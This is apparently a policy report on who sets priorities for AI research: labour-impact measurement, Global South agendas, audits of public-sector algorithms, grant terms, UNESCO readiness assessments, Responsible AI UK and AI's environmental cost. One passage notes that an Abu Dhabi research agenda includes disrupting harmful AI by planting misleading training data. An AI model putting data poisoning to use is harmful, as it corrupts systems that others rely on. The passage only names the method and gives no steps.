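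American politicians have made some of the clearest proposals for compulsory reporting. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) introduced a bill that would require large companies to report how many people they lay off because of AI. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning of GovAI, a research organisation that began in Oxford, have since analysed the options before Congress. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, the most comprehensive proposals for better measurement appear to be in another bill, Senator Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act. These bills concern American jobs, but they could matter elsewhere because American companies hold most of the world's AI usage data, and other governments could more easily set up a reporting system if they had an American one to copy.

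Employers' explanations for job cuts are unreliable because a manager may not know whether AI, a weak market or higher taxes tipped the decision, and has good reason to choose the least embarrassing answer. It would be more useful, and cheaper, to make a handful of AI companies report how much each business customer uses their models, and let researchers work out the effects. This would also spare thousands of small employers from filling in extra forms.

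Britain might not need a new law to require companies to share this data. Since 2017 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics, has been able to order medium-sized and large businesses to provide information it needs for official statistics. The institute has no such power, but it plans to work closely with the statistics office. It could keep its voluntary agreements and ask the office to obtain the data if a company withdrew. It is uncertain how well an order would work against an American company that keeps its records abroad.

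Either approach depends on businesses believing that HMRC will not use research data to investigate them. Ministers have made this harder to believe with a separate plan to update HMRC's powers to demand digital information for tax checks. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) reports that HMRC might be able to ask AI companies how a taxpayer arrived at a figure, though the draft does not mention AI or give access to whole chat histories. Nicola Cain, a consultant at Handley Gill, warned that the plan could raise data protection concerns. A firm that has read about those powers may want a legal guarantee before it lets anyone link its AI records to its tax file.

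If the institute could compel companies to share data, it would depend less on their cooperation, but it would still depend on ministers. The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and it launched the institute at a summit held to promote adoption. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the pace of adoption could decide whether the government has to cut spending. Ministers would have reason to dislike a study showing that companies that adopt AI quickly shed young workers. The Office for National Statistics announces its publication dates in advance and keeps to them even when the figures are unwelcome, whereas the institute has promised only to publish "selected analysis".

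## What do researchers in Africa, South Asia and Latin America put first?

Researchers in Africa, South Asia and Latin America mostly put problems with AI systems already in use ahead of the dangers of future ones. They ask whether software understands the languages people speak, whether anyone tested it locally before a ministry adopted it, and how it affects informal workers, who have no contract. Some also study the most capable models. Because few workers in these regions appear in payroll records, researchers often have to collect their own data. Much of the money for this work comes from abroad, notably Canada and Britain.

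### Three agendas and how their writers chose the questions

Twenty-five researchers wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Seven work for the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, and most of the others work for African universities and research groups, though five have employers in Britain, Canada or Luxembourg. The researchers mention no vote, survey or funder, so they seem to have chosen the topics themselves.

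They sort risks into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, as the first International AI Safety Report did, but most of their examples are African. Malicious use includes police facial recognition in Uganda and an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election with comments written by ChatGPT. The wider effects include the loss of outsourced office jobs and the old electronics that end up on a dump in Accra.

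Their plan has five parts: rules based on human rights; a safety institute for the continent; public education about AI; an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages; and a yearly African Union forum. To show how much is missing, they report that only 11 of 41 African countries had done anything about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The count comes from the Global Center's own index, which uses evidence from November 2021 to November 2023. It therefore leaves out South Africa's 2024 draft AI policy, and the number is probably higher now.

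A meeting in Abu Dhabi in December 2025 used a more formal method. Over three days, the participants agreed on twelve questions for the next decade, published in AI4GS's *AI for the Global South*. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence hosted the meeting and organised it with the Abu Dhabi campus of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Microsoft was the sponsor. Participants first worked with people from their own field, then combined their ideas in mixed groups and voted. The twelve questions cover:

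- people: how to prepare the young for AI, and what AI does to human agency and cultural identity;
- institutions: which national and international bodies are needed, how to build a shared research network, and how communities can control their data;
- technology: how to build cheap AI under local control, involve communities in its design, make it usable in more languages and in speech, and apply it to linked decisions about food, water, energy, climate and health;
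- evidence: how to measure the effects of AI quickly enough to keep up with new versions;
- work: what would help informal workers;
- resistance: how to disrupt AI systems that cause harm.

AI4GS names 44 contributors. Fourteen work for the host university and four for Microsoft's research laboratory in India. Only five work at African or Latin American universities (three and two, respectively), compared with six at universities in the United States. The vote is therefore better evidence about researchers in India and the Gulf than about those in Africa or Latin America. AI4GS includes the question on resistance, which covers methods such as planting misleading data for a model to train on, even though Microsoft was a sponsor.

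The FutureWORKS Collective studies work in general, with AI as one subject alongside climate change and ageing or growing populations. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian state body that supports research in poorer countries, funds it. The programme has 10 million Canadian dollars (CAD) over five years, according to IDRC's *FutureWORKS*. After an open call in May 2023, IDRC chose five organisations from 100 applications to run regional hubs and offered each up to CAD 1.7 million, according to its *Launch of the FutureWORKS initiative*.

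The hubs are LIRNEasia, a think tank based in Sri Lanka; the University of Ghana; the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa; the American University of Beirut; and Red MERCOSUR, a network of South American economic research centres. JustJobs Network, an employment research organisation, coordinates them. IDRC set skills, social protection, low-carbon economies and decent work as the broad themes at the launch. The hubs discussed their priorities at a workshop in Sri Lanka in March 2024, and JustJobs Network's *FutureWORKS Collective* now lists skills, AI, informality, care work and migration as the five priorities. Each hub also writes a research plan for its own region.

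### Languages that models serve badly

A developer can advertise that a model works in Hindi or Bengali after testing it only on the standard form of the language. AI4GS notes that speech differs by region, class and occupation, and that many communities rely on speaking rather than writing. A farmer might ask aloud, in dialect, why a crop's leaves are turning yellow. A test of written grammar cannot show whether the farmer would understand the model's answer or know what to do next. AI4GS therefore argues that researchers should measure whether people can complete a task with the model, rather than counting the languages it covers.

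*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* also warns that if companies choose which African languages to support by market size, speakers of the others could fall further behind. The proposed tests in more than 25 languages would reduce that risk, though Africa has far more languages.

Some money is already available for this work. In 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications for its LINGUA Africa grants, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The projects create datasets, build models and tools, or put language technology to practical use. Each can receive up to $250,000, for a total of at most $6.5 million.

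The hub is African, as were 85 per cent of the applications, but its partners are the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, Google's charity. Microsoft and Google may also benefit, because they could use any datasets the projects publish to improve their own products.

### Systems that nobody tested locally

Governments often install software that no independent party has tested on the people it will affect. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector. The two found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Both work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, and much of their evidence comes from the organisation's own work.

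One of their cases is a national system in a Latin American country they do not name. An academic centre on another continent helped develop it. Every month it gives children a risk score based on 280 variables, such as their parents' education and criminal records, and suggests an alert for those in the top 5 per cent. Eticas checked the model in 2019 and 2020 using data on 3.9 million children. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it.

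The model's main performance score was 0.94, where 1 means it ranked children perfectly and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. It predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separates them from their families, but only about 3 in 1,000 did. At the alert threshold, the model identified 73 per cent of those children.

In a group of 10,000 children, about 30 would be separated from their families. The system would flag 500 children, including about 22 of the 30, and miss the other 8. A social worker who had heard that the model was "94 per cent accurate" might see no reason to visit any of those 8. Most of the 500 flagged children would not be separated, although some might still need help.

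The developers had chosen separation as the outcome to predict because the model could predict it best, but many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month even though they were not in its training data. Indigenous children received higher risk scores although the developers had removed indigenous status from the data. Because the country is not named, outsiders cannot check these findings or learn whether the government has fixed the system.

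Eticas audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system that warns staff when a patient may deteriorate, for the Inter-American Development Bank. The published audit used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9 per cent of the system's warnings about men were correct, compared with only 39.3 per cent of its warnings about women. The system was also more likely to miss deterioration in women of that age than in men. The exact gap is uncertain because the records came from one hospital and probably included few seriously ill young people. Still, the audit gave the hospital a reason to recalibrate the system and warn its staff about the gap.

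Auditors also need access to the systems they examine. Amnesty International tried to examine a system that combines government records in the Indian state of Telangana, but it could not get access and published its method instead. In Buenos Aires, experts examined the city's facial recognition system only because a court ordered it. They found that officials had used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives it was meant to find.

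### Work without a contract

More than two thirds of workers in the Global South are informal, as are over 80 per cent in its poorest countries, according to AI4GS. AI may affect them without causing any recorded layoffs. A street trader, for example, has no employer to dismiss her, but she could lose customers to a delivery app that uses AI to set its prices.

Exposure scores may also mislead, as the ILO and World Bank researchers found when they tested theirs. Helani Galpaya, LIRNEasia's chief executive, raised the same problem at a discussion in New Delhi in January 2026, saying the scores are based on the assumption that tasks are identical in Asia and America (LIRNEasia, 2026).

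IDRC is funding two projects to collect better evidence, each with about CAD 1 million over four years. The University for Development Studies in Ghana will design and check new ways to measure AI use by informal workers and very small firms, according to IDRC's *African Growth and AI Network*. The university will then track incomes, productivity and employment in Ghana and Kenya. The Institute of Policy Research and Analysis in Uganda will survey 1,200 firms and 4,500 workers in Uganda, Kenya and South Africa, and analyse job advertisements. It will link its findings to tax and social protection records where possible, according to IDRC.

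Both projects are still under way. The Ugandan survey will cover an average of 1,500 workers per country. If 5 per cent of them use AI at work, that is about 75 people in each country, too few to reliably compare, say, young women with older men. The researchers could avoid this problem by deliberately including more people who use AI.

Losing work is more serious where social protection is weak. A bank clerk in a rich country who loses her job to software may get unemployment benefit, while an informal worker usually gets nothing. Latin American and South African think tanks studied this in an earlier IDRC programme. They added unions, wage-setting bodies and unemployment insurance to the usual topics of skills, technology, population and inequality, according to IDRC's *Ensuring the future world of work benefits all*. The Ugandan institute plans to go further, with an experiment in supporting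 workers and a supervised trial of rules for digital labour platforms.

Formal office jobs are also a concern, because several African countries have tried to attract outsourced work from abroad. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association cited in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. The telecoms company MTN already uses a chatbot to answer customers.

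In the Philippines, which has a large outsourcing industry, FutureWORKS is funding a workers' group, the BPO Industry Employees Network, to study which ways of organising give call-centre and other outsourced staff more influence. LIRNEasia reports that the study runs from November 2025 to April 2027.

### The people who label data

AI companies need people to label pictures, transcribe speech and rate models' answers. They buy much of this work in poorer countries, where wages are low and workers speak languages that are scarce in existing data. AI4GS objects that the workers earn little and cannot find out what happens to the data, while companies sell the finished models back to the same countries at high prices. It argues that workers should be able to negotiate fair pay, trace how companies use their data and have that data deleted.

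They also accept that labelling gives people an immediate income, and that there is no simple way to regain control of data already handed over. Their case would be stronger with figures on pay and hours, and a comparison with other jobs labellers could get. Without this evidence, a government cannot tell whether a minimum pay rate would raise incomes or send the work to another country.

Galpaya said in New Delhi that automation is already changing or eliminating many of the low-paid labelling jobs in South Asia. Researchers studying these workers should therefore follow the same people over time, because a single survey of those still employed would miss anyone who had already lost the work.

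### How far do grant terms written abroad fix the questions?

Canada and Britain have had most influence through Artificial Intelligence for Development, a five-year partnership between Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry. In August 2025 the partnership invited proposals on AI's social and economic effects in sub-Saharan Africa, offering up to four grants of up to CAD 1 million each. The lead organisation had to be based in an eligible country in the region, but its partners could be elsewhere.

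IDRC's *Call for concept notes* (2025) sets four themes: work and livelihoods, productivity, poverty and inequality, and "AI colonialism", meaning economic dependence on foreign technology and the extraction of value from African data. Relevance to the call counts for 30 per cent of the score and research quality for 25 per cent, so a proposal could lose more marks for being off-topic than for having poor methods. The team counts for 15 per cent, and feasibility, the budget and plans to share the results count for 10 per cent each.

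IDRC staff alone decide which proposals reach the shortlist, and outside experts see only the full proposals that follow. Applicants also have to explain how they will deal with gender, disability and inclusion, and IDRC rejects any proposal that ignores gender. A Ghanaian economist can reasonably see this as outside control, but the gender rule may also improve the research, because women do much of the most insecure work and an average can hide AI's effects on them.

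The funders are foreign, but the detailed questions came from an early 2025 study by Genesis Analytics, a Johannesburg-based consultancy that interviewed people about the biggest gaps in the evidence. The questions include how AI changes entry-level jobs and how much of the value of African data stays in Africa. Applicants could also propose their own questions within the themes. One theme is AI colonialism, which suggests that the funders will pay for research that criticises rich countries, though none of the suggested questions is about how well the donors' own AI projects work.

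FutureWORKS leaves more of the choice to its hubs. They run their own competitions, which must serve the programme's objectives and regional priorities (IDRC, *Frequently asked questions*). The Asian hub built its first call around technology, climate and population change (LIRNEasia, *Towards a sustainable and inclusive future of work in Asia*, 2024). It chose five projects, which run until 2027, and then issued a second call (LIRNEasia, 2025). By May 2026 it was supporting twelve projects, including studies of climate change and city workers in Sri Lanka, and of women's work in garment factories in Bangladesh and India (LIRNEasia, *Ongoing projects*).

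So the funders decide the subject more than the exact question. Their choice of subjects still excludes a lot of research. For example, neither programme would fund a researcher in Nairobi to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Researchers could have even fewer options if aid shrinks. IDRC cites a forecast that development aid will fall by as much as 40 to 60 per cent by 2030, and its grants depend on money from the Canadian parliament or other donors.

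### What India's summit changed in research

The India AI Impact Summit most clearly affected research before it opened in February 2026. The Abu Dhabi meeting was an official pre-summit event, which gave its twelve questions a link to a gathering of governments that a university workshop would not normally have. The New Delhi discussion where Galpaya spoke also took place in the run-up to the summit. JustJobs Network convened it with IDRC's support, and the speakers came from institutions in Sri Lanka, Lebanon, Ghana, Argentina and South Africa.

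These events gave researchers a larger audience, but most of the research had started earlier. IDRC had chosen the FutureWORKS hubs in 2023, and the Canadian and British call on Africa closed five months before the summit. The twelve questions came without a budget, and AI4GS only suggests that funders use them to decide what to support, such as better ways to measure AI's effects.

The LINGUA Africa competition, which opened in May 2026, deals with one of the twelve questions on the Abu Dhabi list. Microsoft is involved in both the competition and the list. The competition may reflect the summit's influence, but Masakhane and its partners had good reasons to fund African languages anyway. A public fund that used the list in its rules for applicants would be better evidence that the summit had changed research.

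### Are safety institutes designed for the wrong harms?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that government AI safety institutes will not fill the gap in testing, because governments designed them to study the most capable models and dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A statistical model used to decide which families a social worker visits is outside that work, however much harm it does. They accept that rich countries have the same gap, but say those countries also have more regulators, auditors and researchers who might notice a faulty system.

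Several of their supporting facts are wrong or doubtful:

- They give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes eleven members, but it has ten.
- They count Kenya and Singapore as its members from the Global South. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, so by the usual definition Kenya is the only one, which helps their argument.
- They put the institutes' average budget at $10 million and give no source. Britain alone planned to spend £60 million a year, or about $80 million. If eleven institutes averaged $10 million, the other ten would have only about $3 million each, so the average would describe neither Britain nor the rest.
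- They call the International AI Safety Report the Network's first report. The two are separate, and the report's interim version came out six months before the Network existed.

They also describe the institutes too narrowly. Singapore's institute wants evaluators to test finished products as well as the models inside them, and India's, which is outside the Network, puts bias and deepfakes first. These errors do not defeat the main argument, because the Network's joint tests used prepared questions, hacking puzzles and simulated office work, and none examined a government system making decisions about real people.

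The institutes may not be the right bodies for this work. An expert on whether chatbots can help people build weapons may know little about child protection, and a national audit office or data protection regulator may have stronger powers to demand records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would rather start with the funders. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, and they want each to make independent evaluation a condition of its funding. Both are auditors, so they would probably gain from such a rule.

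Their proposal to agree on publication in advance is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because it would apply no matter who did the audit. It would also have prevented what happened to the child-welfare report. A development bank could add such a clause to its next loan agreement without waiting for a new law or institute.

### Where the two agendas meet

Countries that build no frontier models can still be harmed by them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by African researchers, calls the risks of these models universal but likely to hurt some places more than others. For example, programs that find software flaws are a greater danger to a government with weak computer security. The PHP flaws of October 2026 took websites offline around the world, regardless of where the models that found them were built.

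The African researchers also warn of cloned voices in mobile-money scams and of armed groups using AI for propaganda. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, but that figure does not show how many involved AI or did any damage. It supports the case for stronger computer security in Kenya more than the claim that AI has already made the threat worse.

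According to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the African Union's 2024 strategy groups the risks of AI into four kinds: harm to the environment, faults such as bias and poor data protection, economic and social effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. None of these is about losing control of AI, but the strategy also calls for governments to prepare rules for the safety and security of advanced systems, and for a yearly conference on the subject.

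The two agendas overlap most in testing across languages. Researchers could use a set of questions in Oromo to test whether a model gives patients sound medical advice and whether someone can trick it into explaining how to make a poison. They would need many of the same translators and native speakers for both tests. The Network's joint tests already cover fraud and Kiswahili, and work on fraud in other African languages would help both a bank in Lagos and a safety institute in London.

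Participants at the Abu Dhabi meeting wanted to study ways for communities to disrupt harmful AI systems. They cited warnings that AI could end civilisation, as well as the danger of companies or governments imposing harmful systems on people. A company's safety team might share the concern about dangerous AI but still oppose the proposed method of poisoning training data, which it would usually treat as an attack.

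An African safety institute could bring more of this work together. Its supporters want it to test locally made systems and the leading foreign models, and to study manipulation of public opinion. They give no budget for it, but say it would need access to advanced computing, which most African research groups lack. It would probably have to ask for help from foreign donors and from the foreign companies whose systems it would test.

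## Who sets priorities for research on responsible AI and on AI's environmental cost?

The UN agency UNESCO and public research funders have the most influence over international research on responsible AI. Four other bodies lead on AI's environmental cost: the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency; the UN Environment Programme (UNEP); and a coalition launched at the Paris summit in 2025. None of the four runs a large grant fund for AI research. They influence the field mainly by deciding what to measure and how.

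### How UNESCO turns principles into questions

UNESCO's work on responsible AI starts from its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which all 193 member states adopted. The Recommendation sets out values and principles and lists areas in which governments should act, including the environment, gender and labour. It is not binding and has no research budget. Governments can agree with all its principles without knowing whether anyone in their country could check a welfare algorithm for bias.

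Member states therefore asked for a way to find out how prepared they were, and UNESCO launched the Readiness Assessment Methodology in December 2022. Guided by a group of experts, staff broke the Recommendation into concrete indicators, according to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*. These indicators can turn a principle such as fairness into a question a national team can answer, such as how many of the country's AI specialists are women. The assessment also covers existing laws and the technical skills of public servants, as ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* reported.

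Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's assessment. A consultancy hired by UNESCO worked through its four phases with the Chilean government in under a year, according to Índice Latam. UNESCO reports that Chile's public spending on research and development was only 0.34 per cent of GDP in 2020. Several of the other results came from existing international rankings, for example of open data and online government services. Using existing data makes the assessment quick and fairly easy to compare across countries, but it leaves out facts that nobody has collected, such as how often a Chilean government algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit. Finding that out would take a new study, which the assessment does not fund.

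India's assessment came out at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. UNESCO (2026) produced it with the IndiaAI Mission, which also runs India's AI safety institute, and with support from an American charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Officials who help write an assessment are more likely to act on it, but they have less reason to look hard for their own failures.

UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said at its ethics forum in Riyadh that 58 countries had completed the assessment by September 2026, according to Arab News' *UNESCO’s Ethics of AI forum opens in Riyadh*. A Vietnamese report, TG&VN's *UNESCO giới thiệu ba công cụ mới về đạo đức AI*, describes the 58 as carrying it out and mentions a UNESCO synthesis of 55 country reports, so 55 is probably the safer count of completed assessments.

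UNESCO also introduced a second version of the questionnaire in Riyadh, with more attention to women and disabled people. Such a change can redirect studies in dozens of countries at once. Governments still have some choice. Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi data and AI authority, told the forum that countries should share principles but fit their policies to national priorities and cultures, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Adapting policies is sensible where laws and languages differ, but a government could use the same argument to avoid a study of police surveillance.

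The UN Development Programme also carries out its own AI assessments, partly in response to requests from governments. It completed 26 between 2024 and 2026 and had ten more under way, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

### How public funders choose

As with AI safety, the EU pays for research on responsible AI mostly through its general research programmes. Horizon 2020, which ended in 2020, gave about €12 million to TAILOR, a network on trustworthy AI led by Linköping University in Sweden. Its successor, Horizon Europe, requires applicants in any field to complete an ethics self-assessment if they plan to develop or use AI. A team that wants to use AI to detect cancer in scans, for example, may have to explain how it will check for bias and how doctors will oversee the software.

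The AI Act also creates demand for research into reliable ways to check data for bias, because companies that sell high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, will have to check theirs.

Like the EU, national research councils can set a theme or let researchers propose their own subjects. In Britain, UKRI added another layer for responsible AI by giving a large sum to a group of universities, which then ran its own funding competitions.

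### Responsible AI UK

That group is Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), led by the University of Southampton. It has £31 million, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. The programme lasts four years according to UKRI and five according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. Five fits the timetable better, because the largest grants could run for 47 months from May 2024, until spring 2028.

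RAI UK planned three to five of these large grants, which it calls Keystone Projects, each worth £2 million to £3.5 million. The grants would cover 80 per cent of a project's full cost, and nobody could be named in more than one proposal, according to RAI UK's *Keystone Projects*. Staff at a university could submit any number of outlines, but UKRI would invite only one full application from each university. These rules probably brought in more institutions, but they also meant that a university with two excellent ideas would lose one before outside reviewers had compared the full proposals.

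RAI UK funded three Keystone Projects, covering health and social care, law enforcement, and financial services. They shared £10.5 million, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). The average was £3.5 million, the maximum for a single grant, so RAI UK chose a few big projects over a larger number of smaller ones. Schools, housing and welfare did not get a Keystone Project. The university describes the law enforcement project as using AI to support police and courts, so "responsible AI" money can help organisations adopt AI as well as question whether they should.

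The latest awards are much smaller. In January 2026, RAI UK (2026) divided nearly £200,000 among 11 projects, or about £18,000 each, which might pay for some workshops and a few months of a junior researcher's time. RAI UK's *Research overview* lists the topics as AI engineering, skills, sustainability, and the costs and benefits of using AI. The University of Warwick's *Supporting the UK’s mission for advanced research in responsible AI* (2026) says these areas reflect "national needs and the UK Government's AI mission". Ministers therefore influenced the topics, even though academics ran the competition.

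RAI UK's future after 2028 is uncertain. In its annual report, RAI UK (2025) estimated that it had attracted at least £3 million from other grants and activities, about a tenth of its original funding. That would help individual teams carry on but would not pay for another programme of the same size.

### Who measures the environmental cost?

The four main bodies want to know different things about AI's environmental cost, as the table shows.

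| Body | What it wants to measure | How it influences research |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity use, peak demand and the resulting emissions | Forecasts, satellite tracking and a public data site |
| ITU | The effects of an AI system over its whole life, from making the hardware to disposing of it | Voluntary technical standards |
| UNEP | AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts, with no fixed list | A report for governments, if it has the money |
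| Paris coalition | Energy, emissions, water and raw materials, as well as discarded hardware | Meetings, publicity and work on common methods |

The IEA publishes the best-known figures on data centres' electricity use. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, and expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. The agency is mainly concerned with whether power grids can keep up, electricity prices and security of supply, and gives much less attention to water and waste.

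The ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems*, published in February 2026, sets out a method for assessing individual AI systems. It deliberately leaves out national, regional and global totals, for which a separate guide is planned for 2027. Companies and governments that want an ITU standard send people to help write it, which gives them a direct say in what gets counted. The listed backers of the guidelines are three Chinese state companies, the equipment makers ZTE and Nokia, the French operator Orange, Colombia and the French telecoms regulator. None of the leading American model developers is among them, although they know far more than anyone else about running the largest models.

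UNEP's role comes from the first resolution on AI by its governing body, the UN Environment Assembly, in December 2025. Kenya had proposed a global stocktake to bring together national data on AI's environmental effects, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly*. In the negotiations, many delegates called the wording on water and energy too prescriptive, while others replied that AI's effects on both were already well documented, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025).

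The compromise asks UNEP for an "information report" on benefits, risks and impacts, if resources are available. UNEP could write such a report from published studies without asking any government for new figures. The adopted text also dropped references to AI's water use, energy use and whole life cycle. The EU, which co-sponsored the resolution, thought it less ambitious than Kenya's proposal but saw it as a clear mandate for UNEP, according to the Council of the European Union's *Seventh session of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA-7)* (2025). The Assembly next meets in December 2027.

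France, UNEP and the ITU launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI in February 2025 with over 100 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 countries, according to UNEP (2025). It now has about 220 members. The coalition is an informal network without legal status, and members do not have to contribute money. It coordinates work on standards, is preparing a guide for public buyers of AI, and has promoted a competition to shrink models so that they use less energy.

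One of the projects it promotes would study the effects of large language models over their life cycle, using up to 16 indicators. Resilio, a Swiss company, is leading the study and plans to finish by the 2027 summit in Geneva. Early in 2026 it had one confirmed partner, the cloud company Exoscale, and was still talking to others. If no big developer joins, Resilio will have to estimate some of the most important figures.

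### Why measurement is the central problem

Most other questions about AI's environmental impact depend on measurement. A hospital cannot choose the less polluting of two models if their suppliers measure different things, and a government cannot tell whether an efficiency rule worked without figures from before and after. ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review of existing methods, found large inconsistencies and widespread reliance on indirect estimates of energy use.

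AI's environmental impact is hard to isolate, partly because AI can share equipment with other services. The same data centre may store family photographs, process bank payments and answer chatbot queries. Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) suggests dividing the emissions from making hardware among its users according to how long each uses it. If making a server caused 2 tonnes of emissions and an AI system used it for six months of its four-year life, the system would be assigned an eighth of those emissions, or 250 kilograms.

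The environmental impact of training is harder to assign to individual models, because developers abandon many training runs and often build one model from another. Someone could make a small model's impact look very low by ignoring the large model that produced its training data. The coalition's document calls for assessments to include these earlier models, but it acknowledges that failed runs are hard to assign to any particular system.

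If a data centre takes 100 litres of water from a river and returns 80, it has withdrawn 100 litres but consumed only 20. A company that publishes just one of these figures can choose the one that looks better. The coalition's experts therefore want both figures reported, along with raw materials in kilograms. They also want researchers to consider indirect effects, such as people using AI more because it has become cheaper to run.

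They suggest that assessments could cover only greenhouse gases at first, because energy data are easier to get, but say that water and materials must become priorities later. This is practical, since waiting for perfect data would mean publishing nothing. But it delays attention to the concerns of places with mines, dry rivers or dumps of old electronics, and standards can take years to revise.

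### From one query to a year's electricity

Google released one of the few company figures in August 2025. It estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, which means that half of prompts used less and half used more. Google had also said that people make more than 5 trillion searches a year on its search engine. If each of those searches used as much electricity as the median prompt, the total would be:

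0.24 watt-hours × 5 trillion = 1.2 trillion watt-hours, or 1.2 TWh a year

This is about a quarter of 1 per cent of what data centres used in 2025. The IEA made a similar comparison for all conventional internet searches and got less than 4 TWh. On these figures, simple questions to a chatbot account for a small part of data centres' electricity use.

Total energy use rises quickly if some queries are more demanding. The IEA says that making videos, long reasoning and work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. If only 1 per cent of the 5 trillion queries used 100 times as much energy as the others, the total would double to 2.4 TWh. If that 1 per cent used 1,000 times as much, the total would reach 13.2 TWh, 11 times the original figure.

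Only the companies know that share. They also know how many queries they receive, how much energy each type uses and how long their machines sit idle. Google's figure leaves out training. It is also a median, so a few very heavy prompts could greatly raise the total without changing the median.

A researcher also needs to know where the computers are to estimate emissions from electricity use. The 1.2 TWh would cause about 480,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only 60,000 tonnes on one that emits 50 grams. Grid emissions figures are often public, but the companies decide which data centre handles each query.

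For this reason, the IEA wants more systematic disclosure from technology companies. It can also collect some data without their help. Using satellite tracking, it found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months. Satellites can detect a building under construction, but not whether the machines inside are training a model or making videos.

### A crowded grid and a data-centre hub

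Britain is short of grid capacity. Developers have proposed about 140 data centres there, which together could need 50 gigawatts, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Many will never open, and the IEA notes that developers often request bigger connections than their data centres need at first. If half of the British projects went ahead and used 60 per cent of the power requested, they would need 15 gigawatts.

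The most urgent research for Britain is therefore about which projects will actually be built, when they will need power and who should pay for new lines. Annual totals are of little help to grid engineers because a data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses as much electricity in a year as one that draws 200 megawatts half the time, but the second needs twice the connection. Engineers also want to know whether operators would cut their use on a cold evening in return for joining the grid sooner.

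Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, has become one of the world's largest data-centre hubs. In February 2026 residents protested about how much water the centres use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. A global average of water use per query is of little use to them, because they need to know how much drinking water each site takes in a dry month and whether it could use treated waste water instead. The state government also needs to know how many permanent jobs a data centre brings, and who would pay for the pipes and power stations if the tenant left.

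Johor also has a stake in how researchers assign environmental damage to countries. If a data centre there answers questions from people in Tokyo or Sydney, Malaysia's figures will include the water use and emissions, and the users' countries will appear to do less damage. The ITU's planned guide to national totals could settle whether researchers count the damage where the machines are or where the users are.

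Britain's and Johor's questions overlap, since Britain also wants to attract data centres and Johor also needs reliable electricity. But a government that sells sites has a stronger reason to keep quiet about their drawbacks, because its neighbours are competing for the same investors.

### Has the turn to security taken money from either field?

The best evidence for this view comes from Britain. Its AI institute stopped working on bias when it changed its name in 2025, and has since been promised another £120 million. RAI UK has £31 million over five years, or about £6 million a year, which is a tenth of the institute's planned budget. RAI UK's awards fell from £12 million in 2024 to £200,000 in early 2026.

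That fall is less severe than it looks because RAI UK committed most of its project money at the beginning, as such programmes usually do, and its three big projects can continue until 2028. The word "security" is also a poor guide to where money goes. UKRI first announced RAI UK's funding in 2023 under the title *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, well before the institute changed its name.

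UKRI is also offering up to £10 million in new funding over two years for research on explainable AI, according to its *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*. Such research could help someone who has been refused a loan find out why. Responsible AI is one of six priorities in UKRI's £1.6 billion AI strategy, according to Griffin (2026). Even 2 per cent of that would be £32 million, slightly more than RAI UK's whole budget.

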